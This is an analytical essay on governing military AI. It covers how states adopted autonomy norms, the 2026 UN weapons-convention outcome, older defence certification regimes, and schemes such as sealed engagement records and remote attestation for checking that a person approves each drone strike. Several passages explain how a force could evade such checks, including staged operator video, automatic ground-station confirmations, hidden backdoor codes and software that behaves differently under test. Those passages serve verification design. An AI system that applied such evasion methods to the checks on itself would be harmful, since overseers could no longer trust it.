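If a ministry adopts these norms to prepare for sales or joint operations, its contracts should show it. The ministry would match its paperwork to the buyer's requirements clause by clause, often shortly before a bid, and might apply it only to exported models. South Korea has a reason to do this because it sells tanks and artillery to NATO members. Such a match in a Korean tender would be good evidence for this explanation, but none appears to be public.

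More than one of these explanations can be true. Japan endorsed an American declaration, belongs to the OECD and plans to operate alongside American forces, so all three could have shaped its guidelines.

### The American turn as a test

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy dropped its five principles, so other governments' responses can help show why they adopted theirs. A government that simply followed Washington would drop its principles too. One that took them from civilian policy would have no reason to change them, and one that wrote them to win American contracts might change only what it sells to the United States.

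Japan, South Korea and Singapore endorsed the A Coruña text, which the United States declined to sign. South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The United States had previously supported the effort but voted against the 2025 resolution. Just Security quotes the US objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

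There is no public sign that any of the four has loosened its national policy. This is only partly reassuring, because a ministry can relax its practice without changing the written policy, and less than a year has passed. It is evidence against the idea that the three endorsers were simply following the current American position, though they could still have copied the American text in 2023 and decided to keep it.

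India had stayed out of the Declaration and the summits while Washington was promoting them, so its case is weak evidence about American influence. European allies have mostly kept the older principles while pressing for faster adoption.

Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the US directive, and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers should take over. They suggest that REAIM could absorb the Declaration's training work. But training needs a host with staff and money, and REAIM's A Coruña summit ended without any indication of a fourth summit.

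### The United Nations talks

The UN process includes the states missing from the American one. Its main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Since 2024 the treaty's expert group, chaired by the Netherlands, has worked on a draft text. By September 2025, 42 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

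Outside the two alliances, the wording of the norms has spread furthest. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, and the core of that description is close to the American definition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text with a definition. Agreeing on a definition does not commit any country to limit these weapons.

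General Assembly votes show broad support for further action on autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, passed the 2023 resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India and Russia voted against it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a committee vote of 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions, and the campaign counted 163 in favour in October 2026.

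The full Assembly votes later in the year, and its totals differ. In December 2024 the United Nations recorded 166 votes in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions, and India no longer voted against. A year later the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolutions are not binding.

Support is weaker where nuclear weapons are involved. A 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems won 118 votes in committee, with 9 against, including France and Russia, according to the United Nations. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained in the final vote.

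The convention's review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the best chance of turning this support into treaty talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it weakened:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the key phrases were in square brackets, the sign of disagreement, with "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate".
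3. On Friday and overnight, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still had the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

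The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, according to JURIST. The Swiss presidency called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it a diluted mandate. The campaigners have the better case on the wording, because either the United States or Russia can veto a binding text in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

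States that want a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can act without consensus. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument. Such a treaty would impose stronger duties, but the largest military powers would probably not join, at least at first.

Research on how norms spread suggests that the absence of the largest powers matters as much as the number of adopters. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that a norm rarely takes off before about a third of states adopt it, and that it also needs the states essential to its purpose. The Seoul text came close to a third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 states, while the A Coruña text has 45. The 98 states open to a treaty are well above that threshold, but they do not include the United States or Russia, whose conduct the treaty would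 most need to change.

### Soft power or groundwork

Sceptics regard the American effort as mainly soft power, and officials gave them reason to. Matthew Johnson, then head of responsible AI at the Pentagon, saw its toolkit partly as a way to promote American values and draw a contrast with China, according to Breaking Defense. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told TheBlaze that the Declaration was "about information sharing not policymaking" and that the most worrying countries were absent. The working groups stopped when a new administration lost interest, which suggests that members had not come to depend on them.

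The opposing view is that ministries cannot share procedures until they agree on what words such as "testing" and "failure" mean. Johnson hoped that aligned processes would spare allies from certifying the same model twice, which depended on this agreement. Japan is the best example for this view, because its detailed review came less than two years after it endorsed the Declaration. But Japan had also written civilian AI guidelines in between, and might have produced the defence rules without any American text.

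The sceptics' view explains the Declaration better, since almost nothing came of it after its sponsor left, but it does not explain why Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the next text without the United States. Those three countries are the most likely to move from agreeing on wording to producing evidence. Japan and Singapore could start with a jointly observed trial in which testers cut a drone's radio link. They could then exchange the records and report whether either ministry repeated the flights.

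## Defence controls that spread, and one that barely did

Some older defence controls have spread much further than the limits on military AI. A Pentagon specification for factory quality grew into ISO 9000, a management standard that companies worldwide now follow. A Pentagon computer security manual grew into a certificate that governments on several continents accept from one another. The control most like an oversight constraint is a lock that stops troops from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and it has hardly spread as a device.

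### A factory rule that became ISO 9000

In 1959 the Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858, a specification that required contractors to run a quality programme. Government inspectors could then rely partly on reviewing how a contractor worked instead of checking its goods. Each contractor wrote its own procedures, but a government representative could reject the programme "whenever the contractor's procedures do not accomplish their objectives", according to Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858*.

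The specification spread because it reduced inspection work. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, says this success led other agencies to write their own versions, starting with NASA three years later. The National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998) traces its spread abroad. NATO adopted the provisions in 1968 as its first Allied Quality Assurance Publication, AQAP-1, and the UK Ministry of Defence adopted AQAP-1 in 1970. The British Standards Institution published a commercial version, BS 5750, in 1979. The International Organization for Standardization drew on all of these for the ISO 9000 series, issued in 1987.

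The reasons for adopting the rules changed over time. Gibbon and Henriksen (2012), in *A Standard Fit for Neo-Liberalism*, argue that Britain promoted the forerunners of ISO 9000 mainly because its industry was uncompetitive, and designed them to give managers a sense of ownership. Customers then drove much of the spread. Certified companies increasingly expected their own suppliers to have a quality system, so the requirement passed down supply chains without a government order.

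ISO 9000 asks a company to document the processes that affect quality, keep records of important decisions, and improve through audits, corrective action and management review. It sets no standard for the goods themselves, which is the usual complaint. Richard Buetow, a quality director at Motorola, joked that a company could get a certificate for making concrete life jackets as long as it followed its documented procedures.

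The Kitemark, a British quality mark for products, was a remedy for this. Lukey explains in *Quality Assurance* that to use it, a manufacturer needed both a BS 5750 system and objective evidence that the product met the British Standard for that product. For the strike drone in earlier sections, the equivalent would be a certified development process plus the trials in which testers cut the radio link.

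The move to ISO 9000 also changed who did the checking. The Pentagon's representative worked for the customer, whereas the registrars who audit companies against ISO 9000 are usually private firms paid by the company they audit. The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3)* (1995) scheduled the department's own specification for cancellation in October 1996 and did not require certification from contractors that used ISO standards instead.

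But ISO 9000 had none of the requirements specific to aircraft and weapons, so large aerospace manufacturers imposed more and more extra documents on their suppliers. *Aerospace Basic Quality System Standard* (1997) describes how the industry then built a single standard on ISO 9001, the most comprehensive part of the series, to combine the requirements of the Pentagon, NASA and the civil aviation regulator. NATO kept its own publications, but Scrimshire notes in *Doing business with the MoD and NATO countries* that the 2016 edition of one of them, AQAP-2110, includes the applicable requirements of ISO 9001. Defence suppliers therefore now follow a civilian descendant of MIL-Q-9858 with military clauses added.

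The Pentagon was slower to apply these habits to its own testing. In 1998 the National Research Council's panel urged it to build a central archive of test data that used the same terms across the services. Courtney found that the services still labelled their data differently in 2026.

### Inspectors who work for another government

NATO also uses its quality publications for something closer to mutual recognition. Under STANAG 4107, one ally's government inspectors check a factory on behalf of another ally. The current edition is NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025), and the procedure works like this:

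1. The buying country asks for an inspection only if it could not check quality properly after delivery and has identified a risk in the product or the supplier.
2. It sends the authority in the supplier's country a copy of the contract, the NATO quality publication that applies and a description of the risk.
3. Inspectors there monitor the supplier. If major deficiencies stop their work, they tell the buyer immediately.
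4. If the buyer has asked for one, an inspector signs a statement about the work.
5. If a defect appears later, the supplier is still responsible. The inspecting government has no liability but must help to investigate.

The service is normally free, though governments can negotiate a charge if the costs are unusually high. With no fee and no liability, allies risk little by agreeing to it. The weakness is that a government whose inspectors miss a fault faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

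The United States ratified the agreement with reservations, and its procurement rules, in DFARS's *246.406 Foreign governments*, still required departments to follow it in May 2026. After decades, coverage within NATO is still incomplete. A March 2025 contact list records no ratification response from Albania or North Macedonia and lists Montenegro's implementation as still to come. Ukraine adopted the agreement as a military standard in October 2025, along with the detailed inspection process in NATO (2025). But NATO reserves mutual inspection for its members and agencies, so adopting the procedure does not entitle Ukraine to those inspections.

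Allies could use the agreement for AI without changing it. Suppose Italy buys an American drone and the contract requires the developer to keep the independent test images separate from the training images. Italy can't check this after delivery, because it can't tell from the finished model which images were used in training. But it could ask the Defense Contract Management Agency, which receives such requests for the United States, to check at the developer's site. No ally is publicly known to have tried this. The inspection would also end at delivery, so it could not establish whether Italian crews later left the confirmation step switched on.

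### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1983 the Pentagon published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. Each grade set the features a system needed and how thoroughly it had to be checked. For example, a C2 system had to identify each user and log their actions, while an A1 system also needed a formal, mathematical analysis of its design.

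A centre run by the National Security Agency did the evaluations, so a European manufacturer that wanted a grade would have had to open its designs to an American intelligence agency. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote joint criteria in the early 1990s, and Canada wrote another set. A company selling the same product in several countries then faced several evaluations. The governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in 1996 and which later became an ISO standard.

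The Common Criteria separate what a product does from how hard someone has checked it. A document called a security target lists the claims. An *evaluation assurance level*, or EAL, from 1 to 7, gives the depth of the check:

- At EAL1, evaluators test the product against a description of its functions.
- At EAL2, they also use design information and look at the developer's own tests.
- At EAL4, they examine part of the source code as well.
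- At EAL7, they need a formally verified design.

A high assurance level can therefore accompany a modest security claim. Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the profile behind it assumed that users were not hostile and would at most make casual attempts to break in. Microsoft continued to issue security patches. A buyer who read only "EAL4" would have missed those conditions, much as a drone buyer who read only "99% reliable" would miss the conditions behind that figure.

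A government body in each issuing country licenses commercial laboratories, supervises their evaluations and signs the certificates. The vendor pays the laboratory. Some countries accept certificates but don't issue them. Cyprus has done this since August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India can issue certificates, so four partners that share little evidence about military AI already have a working channel for sharing evidence about computer security. Britain helped found the arrangement but closed its certification scheme in 2019 and now relies on other countries' certificates.

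Purchasing rules created much of the demand for certification. From 2002 the United States required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems where security was a main function, so vendors that wanted those customers had to get a certificate.

### Why governments narrowed recognition in 2014

Under the arrangement of May 2000, members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. A narrower arrangement replaced it on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cyber security agency, BSI, members recognise certificates based on an agreed product profile, provided the evaluators used it strictly as intended. For other products, they recognise checks only up to EAL2, plus checks of the vendor's procedure for fixing flaws. Certificates issued under the old terms before that date remain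 valid.

The main problem was that certificates were hard to compare. Vendors could write their own claims, so two firewalls at the same level might have passed different tests. Deep evaluations also took so long that a product could be out of date by the time it was certified.

Automatic recognition adds another weakness when laboratories differ in quality, because vendors can choose which one tests their product. Suppose nine laboratories each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time and a tenth misses it 40% of the time. The average is 13%, but a vendor with a weak product will go to the tenth laboratory if it can. Every government that recognises the certificate then relies on a check that misses the flaw 40% of the time.

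An agreed profile reduces this problem by fixing the claims and tests for one type of product. Communities of vendors, laboratories, governments and academics write the profiles, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. That document listed no finished profiles, but a later Common Criteria list includes profiles for biometric unlocking of devices and for products that protect a network's boundary.

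As Common Criteria spread, the checks that governments had to accept from one another became shallower. *Common criteria certificates*, a list kept by the testing company atsec, includes a Nokia network product that received an EAL3+ certificate under the EU's own scheme in September 2026. Under the 2014 terms, governments outside Europe have to accept such a check only up to EAL2. The American certificates on the list are for agreed profiles and give no level.

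*IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia article on the Common Criteria, also reports concerns that nobody controls production after certification and that no permanent staff monitor compliance.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found a lone American sentry guarding such aircraft. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO.

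The locked weapons were on allied territory, but Americans kept the codes, so the host countries were under a constraint they could not switch off. They did not learn how to build the locks, and most had no nuclear weapons of their own to put them on.

An outsider can estimate how well such a lock resists guessing without knowing its design. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. A six-digit lock that shuts down after five wrong tries would give the thief a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it.

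A thief could also try to wire around the lock, so engineers build a modern PAL deep into the weapon. A full explanation of the PAL therefore reveals how the weapon arms. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this dilemma in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology. He argues that sharing depends on the complexity of the technology as well as on politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work together, which takes trust and exposes sensitive details.

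The American record fits this argument fairly well:

- **The Soviet Union** got the idea. In the early 1960s American officials spoke openly about the locks, partly so that Moscow would hear, and Soviet engineers later developed their own.
- **France** got hints. From the 1970s, according to Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989), French scientists described their weapons work and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. Ullman's account covers weapons help well beyond locks.
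- **China** asked for help with locks in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.
- **Pakistan** got equipment for guarding its weapons after the attacks of September 2001, including helicopters and night-vision goggles. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on the programme but had withheld the locks.

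The United States refused to share its locks with Pakistan partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping states outside the recognised five make nuclear weapons. China is one of the five, so its refusal is better explained by American fear of disclosure. Pakistan also had doubts, because a lock of American design might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. Pakistani officials say they have developed their own codes.

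Secrecy was one obstacle to the spread of coded locks on nuclear weapons, and military reluctance was another. Britain had closer nuclear ties with the United States than any other country, and its armed forces could probably have had the technology but did not want it. The Royal Navy had objected that coded locks implied its officers might disobey orders. The Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs with a key much like one for a bicycle lock until it retired them in 1998.

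Having a lock does not guarantee that anyone uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. No foreign government could have settled the question, because no outside body checked these codes. For the same reason, the United States could not test whether Soviet locks worked.

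### Four conditions for spread, applied to military AI

The three cases suggest, but can't prove, that a defence control spreads when buyers demand it, an independent checker exists, the evidence reveals few secrets and the product stays stable long enough to be checked. The controls also took a long time to spread. ISO 9000 came 28 years after MIL-Q-9858, and the Pentagon adopted its AI principles only in 2020, so the lack of a shared certificate for military AI so far is weak evidence that there will never be one.

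| Condition | Quality assurance | Computer security | Nuclear locks | Limits on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers demand it | Yes, in contracts | Yes, in purchasing rules | Mixed; Britain declined | Some European demand; weaker in the United States |
| Independent checker | Government inspectors, later private registrars | Licensed laboratories | None outside the owner state | None with authority across borders |
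| Evidence reveals few secrets | Mostly | Mostly; the laboratory sees the secrets | The idea yes, the design no | Depends on which part |
| Stable product | Less important, since it certifies a process | A problem for fast-changing products | Yes | Firing lock yes, target recogniser no |

**Demand** is harder to secure for oversight rules in military AI than for the quality standards. A quality certificate protects a ministry from its supplier, so the ministry has good reason to ask for one. A rule that a person must confirm each strike also binds the ministry's own troops, and commanders may resist it as the Royal Navy resisted nuclear locks. Most buyers would want proof that the confirmation step works as advertised, but far fewer would want proof that their crews never bypass it, so the first kind of proof could spread faster.

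The Pentagon created the early demand for both standards that spread. It now wants AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", so it is unlikely to lead on human approval. Britain took the lead on quality standards after NATO adopted them, and European ministries could take the lead on human approval by buying only systems whose confirmation step has been tested. Britain has made a start by requiring foreign AI to meet British policy.

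An independent checker would be easier to arrange than it looks, because inspectors working under STANAG 4107 already visit each other's suppliers and several governments license computer security laboratories. But neither group has a published method for testing AI in weapons, and NATO's certification standard, which might have supplied part of one, has not appeared. A laboratory would also need staff with security clearances, and few countries could support more than one or two.

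The Common Criteria partly address secrecy by letting a laboratory see source code that the buyer never does and giving the public only a report. A similar arrangement could work for the drone's confirmation step, since an enemy would learn very little from a count of refused firings. It would work less well for the drone's return after a lost link, because a useful report has to include the strength of jamming that the drone survived. Following Ding's argument about nuclear locks, designers could make the confirmation step a small, separate piece of software, which a laboratory could examine without seeing the rest of the weapon.

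AI does worst on **stability**. The main certificate for Apple's macOS 26 is dated July 2026 in the atsec list, about ten months after Apple released the system, whereas the Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days. A process certificate survives frequent updates because it covers how the developer works, but it gives the least information about the model a soldier is using. AI testers could borrow a compromise from the Common Criteria. For a minor change, the developer submits an analysis of its effect on security and keeps the certificate, while a major change goes back to the laboratory. Retraining a target recogniser would nearly always be a major change.

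The most promising candidate is therefore an agreed profile for the confirmation step alone. It could require that the weapon stay locked without a valid confirmation, and that each confirmation apply to one identified target and expire after a set time or when the link drops. It could also set a minimum number of simulated attempts to fire without confirmation, for which the 2,995 in the earlier assurance case would be reasonable. A laboratory in one country could run the tests, and ministries elsewhere could accept the report until the firing code changed.

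The profile would have to leave out the target recogniser, so each buyer would still need to test for itself how often the software directs the operator to the wrong target.

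## Checking a human-control commitment from outside

A laboratory report on the confirmation step describes the drone the laboratory tested. A rival government would want to know about the drones on the other side's airfields, after a year of software updates and in the middle of a war. The rival also has to assume that the other side would cheat if cheating were useful and safe.

A verifiable commitment between rivals needs five things: a precise promise, observable evidence that differs when a state breaks the promise, access to that evidence, a known chance of detecting a breach, and a response when one is detected. All five are hard to achieve for the promise "a person approves every strike".

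### What the promise would have to include

"Approves" is the hardest word to define. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, point out that the US directive depends on an operator "selecting" a target but does not explain what selecting involves. The operator might have to move a cursor onto the target's image, or only say "Go" when a single group of targets is on the screen. They also ask whether a conscious decision would be enough if the operator used a brain-computer interface.

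One proposal would require the operator to take an unmistakable action to fire and, if there is any doubt about which target is meant, a separate one beforehand to choose it. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. This standard is strict enough to rule out a good deal of current practice, in which software suggests vehicles as targets and a person checks the suggestions.

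The word "every" also needs a clearer definition, because the same proposal exempts some defensive systems that protect people from incoming fire too fast for a human response. A treaty would have to list those systems, or a state could describe almost any weapon as defensive. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Two states could read that phrase very differently and both claim to comply.

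Outside observers also usually can't see whether a person approved a strike, because approved and unapproved strikes use the same drone and missile and leave the same crater. The speed of an attack sometimes points to a breach. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more independent groups than the force could have operators for. Suppose observers see 60 separate targets hit in 60 seconds and believe that five operators were on duty. At ten seconds per approval, those five could have individually approved only 30 strikes. The other 30 may have had no approval, but the operators may instead have approved targets in groups, or the observers may have missed some consoles. Such evidence would justify asking whether a person approved every strike, but it wouldn't settle the answer.

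Access is difficult because no army will let a rival watch its operations room. Altmann rules out real-time monitoring, which could impede military action and give enemies useful information.

### The same drone with different software

A complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, attachment points under the wings and machine guns. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, by Altmann's count, and they will not give them up soon. If a rule allows armed drones but requires a person to approve each strike, inspectors cannot tell from the outside of the aircraft whether it is being followed.

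Gubrud and Altmann wrote that if a drone can already find, track and rank targets, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". Inspectors could in principle read the control program, though armed forces would find that far too intrusive. Even if the program passed inspection, technicians could load a different version after the inspectors left. A permissive action link can be built deep inside a warhead, but the drone's human confirmation step is code that technicians expect to replace.

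The UN draft calls on states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The state that makes the change would carry out the review, so a rival would learn nothing from it.

Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, on a scale that a state would struggle to hide. The argument still holds for large swarms that manoeuvre and fire together, but it is weaker for a single strike drone. On every permitted mission, the drone's recogniser proposes a target and the operator accepts or rejects it. After a few hundred missions, the air force knows how often the software would have been right on its own. It could then remove the confirmation step with some confidence, having gathered the evidence without breaking any rule.

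### Sealed records of each engagement

Since nobody can show in advance that a drone cannot attack alone, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person was in control. Their scheme has since changed in some details, but it works roughly like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data that the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which could be stored on physical keys that they need to operate the weapon.
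2. Software turns that record into a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one bit of the record changes. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command to fire.
4. The console sends the code and the time over the radio link to another glass box on the weapon. That box separately notes when the weapon fired.
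5. An international treaty organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections. The state keeps the full records.
6. Months later, the organisation picks some strikes, at random or because it is suspicious, and asks for the full records. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

If the codes match, the record has not changed since someone sealed it. If the code from the console is also in the weapon's box, the console and the weapon were in contact around the time of the strike. The command must have an earlier timestamp than the shot, or it could not have caused it.

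The scheme reveals less than a software inspection would. Its designers say that a thief who broke into the organisation's database would find only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the times stored beside them would show how many strikes each console had ordered and when. A rival could learn a lot about a force's habits from a year of such data. The full records are more sensitive, because they show how good the cameras are and what operators look for. Altmann suggests waiting to share them until they no longer matter to the fighting, probably not much longer than a year.

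Sealing the records would still leave several ways to cheat. The hash proves that nobody altered the record later, but the record could have been false from the start. A force could let the drone attack alone while an actor at a console pressed buttons in front of a staged or AI-generated video. It could keep some drones without glass boxes and never register them. It could also have an operator approve each of the software's proposed targets within a second or two, and every record would be genuine. Those records would show how quickly the operator approved each target, so a treaty that set a minimum approval time could expose this practice.

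If jamming cuts the link just after the operator confirms a strike, the code may never reach the weapon, and the missing code makes an honest state look as if it broke its commitment. The truck example from the assurance case is worse. The console's record correctly shows that the operator confirmed a truck, but the drone hit a different one. Inspectors would notice only if the weapon's own record included the final images and they compared it with the console's record.

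Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, including many of the cheapest attack drones, also destroy the data they carry. For these, Altmann would have the weapon send its data to the control station just before impact, and the station would compute both hashes. The weapon's data would then no longer be independent evidence, because the state accused of cheating would hold both records until inspectors arrived. Altmann acknowledges that cheating, and ways to counter it, still need systematic study.

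### What a sample of 59 records can show

Suppose a force declares 1,000 drone strikes in a year and nobody approved 50 of them, or 5%. Inspectors ask for 59 records at random. The chance that all 59 are clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Checking 59 records would work almost as well for a force that declared 10,000 strikes, if the same share were unapproved.

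This result depends on complete and true records. A force that wanted to hide its 50 unapproved strikes would start with the records:

| What the force does | Chance that 59 random records expose a breach |
|---|---|
| Declares all 50 strikes honestly | 95% |
| Leaves 25 of them out | 78% |
| Leaves all 50 out | 0% |
| Declares all 50 with faked approvals | 95% × the chance of spotting a fake, at most |

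Asking for more records does not help if the records of all 50 strikes are missing. Inspectors need a count of strikes that does not come from the force's own list. The glass boxes on the weapons provide one, as long as the force has registered every weapon. Missile stocks provide another. If a force bought 1,200 missiles and has 150 left, it has to account for 1,050. If it declares 1,000 strikes of one missile each, it still has to show that the other 50 were fired in training, lost or transferred. Software cannot defeat this old-fashioned check, but the check can't find a breach by itself.

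The response has to allow for honest errors as well. Suppose a force obeys the rule perfectly, but 2% of its records are unreadable because of damaged storage or lost links. A sample of 59 would then include at least one unreadable record about 70% of the time. If the treaty counted each one as a violation, inspectors would accuse most honest states. A better rule would have inspectors draw more records from the same unit and make a formal finding only if the failures clustered, for example around one type of drone or one week of heavy fighting. The treaty should also specify in advance what follows such a finding, such as a challenge inspection, publication, or permission for the other side to suspend its own compliance.

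### Proof of which software is running

Sealed records provide evidence about past strikes. A state might also want to prove that the drones on its airfield still contain the approved firing code. Companies use a technique called *remote attestation* to check that their own servers still contain approved code.

A security chip in the machine holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each program before running it and stores the hashes in the chip. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. If the hash of the firing code matches the one that a laboratory approved, the inspector knows that this code was present at the last start-up.

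The check reveals almost nothing about the code. But someone both sides trust must have read the code and published its hash. Otherwise, the inspector learns only that the drones run the same unknown program. The small, separate confirmation step described in the previous section would make this practical, because its hash would rarely change.

An air force could defeat attestation by wiring a second computer to the weapon release, so that the approved code runs correctly but does not control the weapon. It could also load other software after the inspectors leave, so they would need to repeat the check without much warning. Both sides would also have to trust the chip. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a key installed in an American factory, and vice versa.

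The simplest way for the air force to get around attestation would be to write a program for the ground station that sends a valid confirmation for every target. The drone would still pass every test because its code does wait for a confirmation. Inspectors would have to attest the ground station too, and would still need the video of the operator's hands, so attestation works best as an addition to sealed records. There appears to be no public trial of attestation on armed drones between rival states.

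### Inspection with the secrets shielded

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, because no state will show another how its warheads are built. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead's radiation and displays only whether it passes an agreed test. Altmann names several joint projects on nuclear verification as examples for states to follow, including one between Britain and Norway.

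For the drone, the two sides could build a test rig together. Inspectors would choose a drone by serial number from the line, and the host would replace its missile with a dummy. Behind a screen, the rig would send the drone 2,995 fire commands that lacked a valid confirmation, the same number as in the earlier assurance case. The display would show only how many times the drone released the dummy. A zero would mean that this drone refused these commands on that day. Inspectors would learn little else, except what they could see of the site on the way to the hangar.

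The host might suspect the rig of recording its secrets, and the inspectors might suspect the host of tampering with the rig. The two sides could build several identical rigs, each take one at random to dismantle, and use another for the test.

A deliberate back door is much harder to detect. If the drone skips the confirmation step whenever it receives a secret 32-bit code, there are about 4.3 billion possible codes, and 2,995 random attempts would have less than one chance in a million of hitting the right one. The software might also detect the test rig and require confirmation until the inspectors had gone. A shielded test is therefore poor at finding a lock that somebody has designed to open, though it is good at finding one that is broken or missing. The laboratory that reads the source code has a better chance of finding a back door, but only in the version that the host submits.

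### Joint tests, and who can hold them

Both governments could also watch the same trial. They would see how the drone behaves when testers cut its link, how long operators take to approve a strike and whether they ever refuse one. Each would learn the other's procedure, and both could refer to the trial in a later dispute. The drawback is that the visiting government sees how much jamming the drone survives. The host could also operate the drone differently in a war. A joint test therefore shows what a system and its crew can do, but is weak evidence of what they will do later.

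That may be enough among allies. Engineers from the three AUKUS countries have already jammed one another's vehicles, and NATO inspectors visit factories on one another's behalf. An ally can go further and post an officer to the unit that flies the drones, who will notice if crews leave the confirmation step off. Allies mostly worry about a careless crew or a change of policy, and they can respond by withholding data, bases or spare parts. They don't need glass boxes for this, although a drone's seller might want them.

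Rivals have no such officer in the room. They also have more reason to cheat, and they might exploit any weakness they discover in a test. But rivals have exchanged military information before. Under the Vienna Document, which the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe still maintains, states share data on their major weapons and accept observers at manoeuvres. Altmann would extend this to uncrewed weapons, with states sharing photographs and dimensions of each type and allowing regular visits to bases. Observers at an exercise could then count the consoles and the drones, which would make estimates like the one about five operators and 60 targets much firmer. China is not part of the Vienna Document, so it and the United States would have to start from nothing.

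### What Washington and Beijing have said

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. He also said neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control a good place to start.

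The 2024 statement includes no way to check compliance, and adding one would be unusually hard. An outsider could not sample nuclear launches, since everyone hopes there will never be one, and would have to judge the command system itself, which is among the most secret things a state has. The wording also permits AI to analyse warnings and recommend a launch, as long as a person makes the final decision, however little time that person has.

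In September 2026 Xi visited the White House and again asked for AI to remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

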